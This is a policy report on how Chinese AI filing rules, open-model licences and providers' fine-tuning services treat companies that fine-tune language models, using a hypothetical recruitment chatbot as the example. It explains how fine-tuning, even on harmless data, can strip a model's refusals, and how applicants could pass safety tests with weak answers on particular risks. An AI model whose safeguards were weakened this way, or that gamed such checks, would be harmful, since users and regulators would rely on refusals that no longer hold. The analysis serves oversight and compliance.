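- A company that wraps another firm's model in its own product, or calls it through an API, can itself be providing a service to the public.
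- A foreign product is covered if someone uses it to serve the public in mainland China.

The recruitment firm's ranking tool would probably be exempt from the Measures, because only recruiters at client companies use it. Under the EU's AI Act, the same tool is high-risk because it ranks applicants, even if they never see it. If a client let applicants chat with the tool, the Measures would probably apply.

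If the firm set up in Guangzhou and launched a free chatbot that advised anyone on CVs, interviews and pay, it would clearly be offering a public service. However, Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability". The firm could argue that interview tips don't mobilize anyone, but users could also ask about mass layoffs or strikes, so launching without asking the regulator would be risky.

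Article 17 also requires an algorithm filing, which is separate from the filing of the AI service. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must describe how its algorithm works and submit its own assessment of the algorithm's security. Other rules, on synthetic content, extend this duty to "technical supporters", according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI regulation. A company that fine-tunes a model for somebody else's public chatbot might therefore have to file its algorithm even though it never deals with the public.

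### Filing or registration

A service that needs approval goes through one of two procedures. Filing (*bei'an*) involves a security assessment and ends with a national-level review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Registration (*dengji*) is lighter, and the CAC's local offices handle it. Under the current wording, in the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026), registration is for applications or functions that "directly call" the capabilities of a filed model, through an API or by other means.

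Neither the notice nor Guangzhou's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which repeats the "directly call" test, mentions fine-tuning. The natural reading is that a company that has fine-tuned a filed model no longer calls that model directly but calls a different one that nobody has assessed, so the company needs its own filing.

Other official documents support this reading. In February 2024, the technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published safety requirements for filings, known as TC260-003 and available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). The requirements include a clause on services based on a third party's model, which would be unnecessary if building on a filed model always removed the need to file. They also count the data used for "optimization training"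 as training data that the applicant must check. In practice, institutions seem to treat fine-tuning as a separate category. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form on which staff and students declare their AI projects, has separate boxes for training a base model, fine-tuning one and building an application.

Neither the notice nor the guide sets a minimum size for a change, so they seem to require a filing whether a company trains a model on ten examples or a trillion tokens. Covering small changes makes sense for safety, because researchers know that a few examples can remove a model's refusals. But it also catches a company that only taught a model to sign off politely. A local office might overlook such a change. A firm with a borderline case should probably call the enquiries number in the guide.

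| How the careers chatbot uses a model | Likely procedure |
|---|---|
| Calls a filed model through an API and adds written instructions | Registration |
| Downloads a filed open-weight model and runs it unchanged | Probably registration, as a call "by other means" |
| Fine-tunes a filed open-weight model on the firm's correspondence | Filing |
| Fine-tunes a filed model on its developer's servers and calls the result through an API | Probably filing, because the model that answers is not the one the CAC reviewed |
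| Calls a foreign or other unfiled model | Not eligible for registration |

This difference gives small companies a reason not to fine-tune. The firm could put its advice into the chatbot's instructions, or let the chatbot look things up in documents, and still need only to register. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* recommends that foreign companies do something similar by building an app around a model that has already been filed. Even AppInChina, which sells help with these procedures, says only that such an app will "likely" need nothing more than registration.

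### Foreign and unfiled base models

If the firm fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model such as Llama, it could not register, because registration requires a filed model. It is less clear whether the firm could file. TC260-003 requires a provider building on a third party's foundation model to use a filed one. Even if the chatbot behaved well, a Llama model that nobody had filed in China would not meet this requirement.

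A national standard with almost the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The committee based it on TC260-003 but left this clause out. The full text is available in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The omission could mean that a company may now file a service built on an unfiled foreign model if it passes the tests. It could also mean that the regulator prefers to handle the matter in its reviews rather than in a public standard.

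The Peking University form requires a project that fine-tunes a model to state whether the base model is domestic or foreign, whether it has been filed and, if so, under what number. The university is not the regulator, but it probably collects filing numbers because it expects to be asked for them. This suggests that the base model's origin still matters, and a firm that wants a predictable outcome is better off starting from a filed model.

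### What the test contains

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended rather than compulsory. But according to its introduction, this standard supports filing, registration and testing, so an applicant that ignores it is unlikely to succeed.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

1. Violations of "socialist core values" (8 risks), including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.
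2. Discrimination (9 risks), for example by ethnicity, gender, age, occupation or health.
3. Commercial violations (5 risks), such as copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets.
4. Violations of other people's rights (7 risks), including danger to their health, defamation and invasion of privacy.
5. Inaccurate or useless answers (2 risks), mainly a concern for services such as medical information and psychological counselling.

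The applicant builds three banks of test questions and draws random samples from them. The first bank tests whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. The second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer even though they may sound sensitive.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Required coverage | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
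| Generated content | 2,000 | 50 questions for each risk in groups 1 and 2, and 20 for each other risk | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Should refuse | 500 | 20 questions for each risk in groups 1 and 2 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Should answer | 500 | 20 questions on each of 13 topics | 300 | At most 5% refused |

TC260-003 has the same numbers, except that it required separate keyword and classifier checks, on 1,000 questions each. The 2025 standard puts the 90% pass mark in its main text but the two refusal rates only in an appendix of reference methods, which gives a reviewer more room to depart from those rates.

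The third bank prevents an applicant from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its topics include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The bank for a specialized model may omit topics outside the model's field, but questions on those topics then go into the bank of questions the model should refuse. The careers chatbot could therefore decline to discuss martyrs, but it would have to answer questions about age and occupation.

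The most important detail for a fine-tuner is a note defining "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A firm whose fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals therefore cannot pass by adding a filter to catch the bad answers. Guangzhou's guide lists two kinds of test account for applicants to provide, one with their additional content controls on and one with them off, which allows the authorities to check this.

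The refusal requirement is also strict enough to catch the kind of damage that training on harmless data can cause. If the Chinese questions gave the same results as the tests by Zhang and colleagues, their Llama model would pass before its training on school maths problems but fail afterwards, when it would refuse only about 92% of the questions. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions are different.

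### From sample to result

The careers chatbot, fine-tuned on 20 million tokens of recruitment correspondence, might produce results like these (the numbers are invented):

| Check | Needed to pass | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers checked by people | At least 900 acceptable | 936 | 951 |
| 1,000 answers checked by software | At least 900 acceptable | 919 | 940 |
| 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 refused | 276 | 288 |
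| 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 refused | 9 | 18 |
| Result | All four | Fail | Fail |

On the first attempt, the chatbot refuses only 92% of the questions it should refuse. After the firm trains it further on examples of refusals, it refuses 96% of them, but it now also refuses 6% of the questions it should answer. The firm has to find a version that meets both limits, because the 2025 standard requires a model to meet every limit.

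An overall pass rate can hide a complete failure on a single risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that gave discriminatory answers to all 25 and acceptable answers to the rest would still score 97.5%. The same can happen in the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank concern age, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and a chatbot that answered those 12 but refused the rest would score 96%. A careers chatbot that advised everyone over fifty to stop looking for work could therefore pass both tests. The firm could prevent this by setting a pass mark for each risk, which the standard allows but does not require.

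The samples are also small enough for chance to affect the results. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% on such questions would pass the refusal test about one time in ten.

### Checking the correspondence

The standard also covers training data, which it defines to include fine-tuning data. If more than 5% of the content from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the firm may not use that source. It must then filter the data and check samples of it. People must read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable. Software must check at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable.

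If the correspondence consists of 40,000 letters of about 500 tokens each, the firm has to read one letter in ten. Illegal content may be rare, but almost every letter will contain a name, an address or a work history. The 4% allowance does not apply to personal information. For each item in the sample that contains personal information, the firm needs the person's consent or another legal basis, and sensitive information such as health records needs separate consent. Removing the personal details before training would be easier than writing to thousands of former applicants for consent.

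The firm cannot inspect the original model's training data because only the upstream developer has it. TC260-003 lets an applicant mark a requirement as "not applicable" with an explanation. This would be acceptable here because TC260-003 also requires the original model to have been filed already, and the upstream developer would have had to check its own data for that filing. The 2025 standard does not require the original model to have been filed, and it gives no guidance on how a fine-tuner should account for data it has never seen.

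### Applying for a filing

Guangzhou's guide describes six steps:

1. The firm notifies the provincial internet office and receives the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents.
3. It assesses the service internally and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the firm revises the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
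6. The national CAC reviews the documents and carries out its own technical review. If the service passes, it receives a filing number. If not, the firm has to start the filing again.

The file contains the filing form, the security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries. A company that only registers submits mostly the same documents, without the assessment report.

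TC260-003 lets a company do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If the company does it, the legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal side must sign the report. One person may sign in two of these roles, with a note explaining this. In a firm of twelve, the signers would probably be the founder and one colleague, and neither could later deny knowing about the assessment.

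Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that it had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving applicants individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The city had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in China. Filing may take longer in other provinces, where officials have had less practice.

The Guangzhou guide lists no official fee, and the main cost is likely to be labour, which would be substantial for a free chatbot. Staff would have to check 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal tests by hand. At two minutes each, that would take about 187 hours, or nearly five weeks of one person's time. The firm would also have to write or buy at least 3,000 test questions and repeat part of the work after every failed attempt.

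### After the launch

After filing, the provider must update its question banks at least once a month and its keywords once a week, employ people to monitor the answers, and run a channel for complaints. It must also suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. If it wants to train its model on users' chats, it must let users opt out within about four clicks. In its notice, the CAC asks providers to display the model's name and filing or registration number, so users can look up which model is behind a service.

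The rules cover retraining less well. Under the 2025 standard, the provider must repeat its in-house assessment after "important" updates and keep the records. The standard does not define "important", so the firm would have to decide whether a second round of fine-tuning on new letters qualifies. It should assume so, because even a small amount of training can weaken a model's refusals.

Article 17 also requires providers to notify the regulator of changes to their filing. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and a change to the details of one existing service. More than 1,100 services had been filed by then, and Chinese developers update their models often. Either most retraining does not count as a change to the filing, or most providers do not report it. Either way, many of the models people are using are probably newer than the versions the regulator tested.

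### How many services have filed

| Date | Filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest figures are from the CAC's notice. The earlier ones are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, filings grew by two thirds and registrations more than doubled. Registrations may have grown faster because more companies were choosing to build on filed models without changing them, but the totals don't include companies' reasons for choosing registration.

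As ABC Color points out, these are counts of services and applications, not of models or companies. The CAC does not say how many of the filed services run on a fine-tuned version of someone else's model. It also gives no figures for rejected applications or test scores, so outsiders cannot tell how often the review catches a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Some evidence suggests that the CAC acts against services that break the rules. In July 2026 it announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Some of those products may have lacked a filing, but the total does not show how many.

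### Politics and self-assessment

Foreign critics object mainly to the political content. The introductory note to CSET's translation of the 2024 draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, describes the standard as primarily a means of preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A related draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, covers the data used for pre-training and fine-tuning. The note in CSET's translation says the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. Human Rights in China, a campaign group, argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* that political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are designed.

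The criticism is fair, but the test is broader than it suggests. CSET's own examples of objectionable content include hate speech, pornography and defamation, which companies elsewhere also train their models to avoid. The main question bank must include at least 400 questions on socialist core values, some of them about terrorism or pornography, and at least 450 on discrimination. For a careers chatbot, the discrimination questions are the most useful part of the test. The applicant can choose the subjects of another 870 questions, and a cautious applicant may well choose politics, where a mistake could do it the most harm.

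None of the 31 risks is about help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is a more practical weakness for anyone worried about dangerous uses. TC260-003 told providers to watch for both, and for AI that deceives people or copies itself, but set no test. The 2025 standard dropped the passage. Applicants could include questions about weapons under the categories for terrorism or danger to people's health, but they don't have to.

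The authorities present the system as a way to promote innovation while keeping it in order, and Beijing's government treats its 216 filed models as an achievement. Companies that have to pass the test, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the 2025 standard that sets it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement probably made the test workable, and may also help explain why a model can pass even if one in ten of its answers is unacceptable.

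The applicant writes the questions, draws the sample and judges the answers, so it could make the test easy without breaking any rule. The provincial office's own test is the main protection against this, but the Guangzhou guide does not specify its contents or number of questions. CSET doubts that the regulator can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

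Even so, the careers chatbot would face a more direct check of its refusals than the EU or American rules impose on a firm of this size. The firm would have to measure how often its fine-tuned model refuses without help from filters, and an official would test the model before the public could use it. The firm would not have to run the same questions on the original model, so it might pass without learning how fine-tuning had changed the model.

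## What open-model licences require

A licence applies to anyone who downloads the weights, however little they train, so it can bind fine-tuners that no statute covers. The recruitment firm has no duties under the EU's rule for modified models or the American frontier laws, but when it downloaded its original model it accepted a licence that sets conditions for changing the model and passing it on. None of the licences compared below requires a safety test after fine-tuning.

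### The terms side by side

Meta wrote its own licences for Llama, as Google did for older Gemma models, and both attached lists of forbidden uses. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) combine a similar list with a standard text that any developer can adopt. Stability AI used the version for models, OpenRAIL-M, for early releases of its image generator Stable Diffusion. Apache 2.0 and MIT are ordinary software licences and forbid no uses. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its open-weight gpt-oss models, Alibaba chose it for many of its Qwen models, and DeepSeek uses MIT.

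For Llama, the table follows Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, which covers the newest Llama models, uses the same template.

| Question | Llama | Gemma 3 and earlier | OpenRAIL-M | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid any uses? | Yes, in a use policy | Yes, in a use policy | Yes, in an attachment | No | No |
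| Must the fine-tuner pass the restrictions on? | Yes, by including the licence | Yes, as an enforceable term in its own contracts | Yes, as an enforceable term in its own contracts | There are none, but the licence text must go along | There are none, but the licence text must go along |
| Must it mark its changes? | No | Yes, in modified files | Yes, in modified files | Yes, in modified files | No |
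| Must it name the original model? | Yes, publicly and in the new model's name | In a notice file | Only by keeping existing notices | Only by keeping existing notices | Only by keeping existing notices |
| Must it test for safety after fine-tuning? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Who bears liability? | No warranty, and the fine-tuner indemnifies Meta | No warranty | No warranty | No warranty | No warranty |
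| Can the licensor end it? | Yes, for a breach | Yes, for a breach | It may restrict uses that breach the licence | Patent rights end if the fine-tuner sues over patents | No clause |

Some developers add conditions to a standard licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is the MIT licence with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. A download page that lists a licence as "MIT" may omit such conditions, so a fine-tuner should read the licence file itself.

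### Names and indemnities under the Llama licence

If the recruitment firm's original model were a Llama model, the firm would have to supply a copy of the licence with its tool and display "Built with Llama" on its website, in the product or in the documentation. It would have to do both whether it offered the tool as a download or sold access to it online. If the firm distributed the fine-tuned model, it would also have to begin the model's name with "Llama".

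The naming rule also covers models trained on a Llama model's output. If the firm had Llama write sample letters and then fine-tuned a Qwen model on them, it would have to put "Llama" at the front of that model's name too. The name helps with safety mainly because a buyer can see from it which original model to look up.

Meta supplies Llama without warranty and makes the licensee solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute the model. The licensee must also indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from its use or distribution of the model. If an applicant sued Meta over an abusive letter from the recruitment tool, the firm would have to cover the cost. But a company of twelve could pay little of a large claim. The indemnity is also missing from the licence's list of clauses that survive termination, so the firm could argue that it ends with the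 licence.

A few terms depend on who the licensee is. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes a Llama 4 term that withholds rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the EU. All the Llama 4 models Meta has released are multimodal, so a firm with its main office in Lyon could not fine-tune any of them, although it could still use the text-only models from earlier generations.

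### Forbidden uses

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires licensees to promise not to use the model, or "allow others to use" it, for illegal activity, including terrorism and the exploitation of children. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits uses including spam, malware and the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine and law.

The RAIL lists can rule out ordinary businesses. The Stable Diffusion version forbids giving medical advice, so the health chatbot discussed under liability law would breach such a licence even if its answers were safe. It also forbids fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. The recruitment tool could breach that clause if it rejected applicants without a recruiter's involvement. A company should check the list before it pays for training, because testing the model afterwards would not make a forbidden use permissible.

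Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* and OpenRAIL-M require a fine-tuner to write the restrictions into its own contracts. The recruitment firm would have to ban its clients from the same uses, and could then enforce the ban against an employer that misused the tool. Google's terms also let a fine-tuner add its own conditions for the modified model if they don't conflict with Google's, so the firm could require its clients to have a recruiter review every rejection.

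All these lists restrict what people do with a model but set no standard for how the model behaves. A firm could comply while distributing a model that refuses no requests, provided nobody used it for a forbidden purpose.

### Deliberate and accidental loss of refusals

Some clauses protect safeguards. Google forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" and intentionally making a derivative model violate Google's policy. Meta's policy for Llama 4 also forbids intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Someone who fine-tunes either company's model on harmful examples to remove its refusals would probably breach these terms, even with only ten examples. The amount of compute used for fine-tuning doesn't matter under these terms, whereas it might determine the outcome under the EU guidelines.

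A recruitment firm that fine-tunes a model on letters is not attempting to circumvent its safeguards, even if the model answers harmful requests more often afterwards. The licences therefore cover the deliberate removal of refusals but not their accidental loss.

The Llama policy also forbids a licensee to withhold known dangers of its AI system from end users. This is the closest that any of the five licences comes to a safety duty for an honest fine-tuner. If a firm tested its fine-tuned model and found that it answered five times as many harmful requests as the original, it would have to tell its users. If it never tested, it would know of no danger and have nothing to disclose. The clause therefore puts less of a burden on a firm that doesn't test. Product liability law has the opposite effect, because a company without test results has little evidence to defend itself with.

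The duty to mark changes adds little information about safety. Under Apache 2.0, a line in the repository such as "fine-tuned on recruitment letters" is probably enough. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and save a small additional file, so the fine-tuner could argue that they have not modified any file. In either case, a reader learns that the model has changed but nothing about what it will refuse to do.

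Meta doesn't ask for tests even when it addresses fine-tuning. In its FAQ, Meta allows developers to fine-tune Llama for languages the model does not officially support, provided they follow the licence and the use policy. A developer that adapted Llama to Icelandic would not have to check whether it still refused harmful requests in that language.

### Google and Meta switch to Apache 2.0

Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence on 2 April 2026 (Seroter, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, 2026). Earlier versions came with Google's own, more restrictive licence, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. Google counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma models at the launch (*Gemma 4*, 2026). Those variants descend from the older generations, so the older terms still apply to them. A firm fine-tuning a model in 2027 would have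 to pass on the older licence's use restrictions if it started from one of those variants, but not if it started from Gemma 4.

Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released on 10 August (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, called its licensing "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). If the recruitment firm switched from a Llama model to Muse Glimmer, it would no longer have to indemnify Meta, name the original model or follow a list of forbidden uses.

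The model card for Muse Glimmer recommends that developers run their own safety tests, but this is not a licence condition. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for the compressed version, also refers to a usage policy, but has a placeholder where the link should be. The card treats any use that Apache 2.0 prohibits as out of scope, although Apache 2.0 doesn't prohibit any particular use.

These releases go against an earlier trend. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences allowing open use accounted for a shrinking share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly because licences with acceptable use policies were replacing them. Both companies had helped to establish that trend, though their decisions may not reverse it.

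The change in licences does little harm to safety when fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident, because the older licences did not require anyone to detect this. It does more harm when someone removes refusals on purpose. Google could accuse a person who did this to Gemma 3 of breaching its terms, but Gemma 4's licence has no clause against it.

### How often restrictions disappear

Licence restrictions only work if they carry over to derivative models. The largest study of whether they do is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025). They collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where uploaders can record a model's licence and the model it came from. They then compared the licence labels in 320,065 pairs of original and derivative models.

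The licence label had changed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000. The researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of all changes followed this order. The Gemma licence came first, followed by two Llama licences. The licences near the end were mostly permissive or copyleft, which means that derivatives must keep the same terms. Gemma's label changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Gemma's use restrictions.

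The 15% counts all licence changes, including those that replaced one permissive licence with another and so dropped no restrictions. The figure is also pulled down by the many original models that had no restrictions to lose. If, for example, 64,000 of the pairs began with a restrictive licence and 32,000 of the changes removed it, half of the restrictive licences would have disappeared, but the overall rate of change would still be 15%. Laufer and colleagues do not report the share of restrictive licences that were dropped, so it could be well above or below 15%.

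Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python programs that load any of 9,112 popular models. They checked whether the licences in each program's repository were compatible with the model's licence. Of 362,424 links between a model and a program, they classed 35.5% as violations. Most violations involved a program that had only a permissive licence but used a model with a machine-learning licence, a category that includes Llama and RAIL. Only 0.4% of the programs using such models kept a machine-learning licence.

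The violation rate depends heavily on which licences count as compatible. It falls to 3.2% under the rules from the EU's licensing tool and to 1.1% under those from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue, fairly, that these rules don't cover the special terms in model licences. But their own figure of 35.5% probably overstates the number of breaches. A program can load a model by fetching it from Hugging Face with one line of code. The repository then contains no weights, and whoever runs the program gets the model from its original page, under its original licence. An MIT label on the code would not relicense the model. The 35.5% is more convincing as a measure of how often programmers fail to mention a model's restrictions.

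*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the same research group, reports a similar pattern in 232,270 chains that lead from a dataset through a model to an application. Machine-learning licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a coding model with a RAIL-type licence, and declared a licence of their own, 314 dropped StarCoder's terms. The 4.2% rate is higher than the earlier 0.4%, but the two studies chose and counted their cases differently, so the difference is not evidence of an improvement. The newer sample is also unusual because it includes only models that name their training data, which about 7% of the models on Hugging Face do.

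Neither study by Jewitt's group separates fine-tuned models from originals, so none of this research shows what share of fine-tuners drop the restrictions they inherited. Many probably do, given the direction of the changes in Laufer's data.

Developers also neglect the simpler duties in permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of them, although all three licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include it. Of the applications built on models that did have a proper notice, only 5.75% kept it. A fine-tuner may be unable to comply because the upstream developer never included a copyright notice for it to preserve.

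Much of this looks like carelessness. In the 2025 study, choosing a different licence for the program would have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs. A fine-tuner can sometimes comply just by copying the original licence and notices into the new repository and correcting the label.

### Who can enforce a licence

The licensor is the obvious claimant, and could sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or both. For Llama, the licensor is Meta's Irish company if the licensee is based in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and its American parent otherwise. Either would have to sue in California.

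Whether a licence is enforced through copyright or contract matters because copyright, unlike a contract, binds people who never agreed to it. Jewitt and colleagues point out that courts have treated the conditions in open-source software licences as enforceable copyright conditions, and they compare models to software components. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, a false licence label could make the original terms hard to enforce. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads it as "MIT", and a company downloads it in good faith. Meta could argue that anyone who uses the model accepts its licence, but a court might not bind a company that had never seen the terms. Meta would find it even harder to enforce them against the company's customers.

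Some licence breaches are easy to see. Anyone can check whether a public model derived from Llama has "Llama" in its name and includes the notice file and a copy of the licence. Anyone can also download the weights and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, although weaker refusals alone would not prove that the fine-tuner meant to remove them. When a company keeps its fine-tuned model on its own servers, outsiders may not know which model it started from. A forbidden use inside a private company is even harder to detect. Meta provides an email address for reports of policy violations and unlicensed uses, which suggests it depends at least partly on other people to notice breaches.

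After a breach, Meta can end the licence, and the licensee must then delete the model and stop using it. In the older Gemma terms, Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", quoted in a developers' forum thread, *How are you handling Gemma’s license for commercial apps?*. In practice, this could work only against customers that use Gemma on Google's own cloud.

Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Jewitt and colleagues (2025) cite a case of a model's developer suing over a fine-tuned model. Laufer and colleagues infer from the drift in licences that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. However, rights holders have taken action over data and ordinary software. According to Jewitt and colleagues, the Danish Rights Alliance forced Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that had circulated labelled as MIT-licensed, to be withdrawn in 2023.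 They also cite a Court of Milan ruling that a company which breaks the terms of BSD-4-Clause, a short permissive licence, loses its rights under it, so selling the software becomes infringement.

If copyright covers the weights, a licensor could use similar reasoning against a fine-tuner that left out a required notice. It would gain little from suing a twelve-person recruitment firm, and would more likely sue a large competitor that hid its model's origin. Even a successful claim would do little for the fine-tuned model's users. Meta could require the recruitment firm to add the missing notice, or end the licence, but the licence gives it no right to make the firm restore the model's refusals.

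## Fine-tuning through a provider's service

None of the open-model licences requires a safety test after fine-tuning, but OpenAI and Microsoft automatically test a GPT model that a customer fine-tunes on their servers. Both companies also scan the training data, and they refuse to release the model if it fails. They do this even if the customer doesn't know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Microsoft runs its service on Azure, its cloud platform, which also hosts open-weight models such as Llama.

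### Which models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, it has accepted jobs only from organizations that had fine-tuned before, and since 2 July only from those that had also used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Even these customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with the models that customers fine-tuned from them. At the start of December, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed only models from those two families as available for fine-tuning. Customers that move to a GPT-6 model will apparently have to steer it with written instructions and examples instead.

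Microsoft is giving its existing customers longer, according to the June 2026 version of Microsoft's retirement schedule:

| Service and base model | Existing customers can train until | Fine-tuned versions run until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure: GPT-4o | At least 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Azure: GPT-4.1 | At least 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
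| Azure: o4-mini | At least 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

Many businesses still depend on these models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models.

New Azure customers have fewer options. Under the same schedule, they could no longer train the models in the table after Microsoft retired the base versions in October 2026. In May, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also listed GPT-5, for a closed group of customers, and previews of four open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-32B, Ministral-3B and gpt-oss-20b. A company starting on Azure now will therefore probably have to fine-tune an open-weight model.

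### What the customer agrees to

Suppose the recruitment firm already fine-tunes models on Azure, and that in December 2026 it trains GPT-4.1 mini on its 20 million tokens of correspondence instead of downloading an open-weight model.

Version 2.0 of the code of conduct in Microsoft's contract, from April 2025, requires customers to ensure that their applications are tested thoroughly and continuously and are "subject to appropriate human oversight". The firm must also limit misuse through controls on inputs and outputs, tell people when AI produced a result, and give users a way to report problems. It may not let the tool make decisions that could affect someone's employment opportunities without appropriate human oversight, so a recruiter would have to review the tool's rejections. Microsoft can cut off a customer that it believes has broken the code.

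The testing clause requires more of the firm than any of the open-model licences does. But it doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, and the firm doesn't have to send its results to Microsoft. If the firm never tested anything, Microsoft would probably find out only after something went wrong.

Microsoft's advice is stricter than its contract. In a transparency note on the limits of the models it hosts, Microsoft recommends avoiding uses that could affect people's access to employment, and suggests meaningful human review to reduce the risk. As an example of unfair treatment, it says a résumé-screening system trained on data from a male-dominated industry may withhold jobs from women. If the recruitment tool did this, the firm could hardly claim the risk was unforeseeable, because its supplier had described it.

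OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* tells customers to "conduct your own evaluations of the fine-tuned model" to make sure it suits their use. As advice in a technical manual, this is a weaker basis for a duty than Microsoft's code. But OpenAI can cut off an entire organization's access for repeated policy violations, according to its *Safety checks*.

### Screening the training file

The firm turns its letters into request-and-reply pairs and uploads them in a file. Before training starts, Microsoft scans the file for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If the scan finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the firm gets a message naming the categories. The firm pays nothing for the failed job, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*.

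Almost any collection of recruitment letters would pass the scan. The scan is useful against customers who upload openly harmful material, but harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Harmful examples in a file are also a poor guide to what the model will do after training. In the experiment that Stanford HAI described in 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo began to help with bomb-making and malware even though none of the training examples covered those tasks. The researchers concluded that the training had removed the model's safeguards in general rather than teaching it specific new behaviour.

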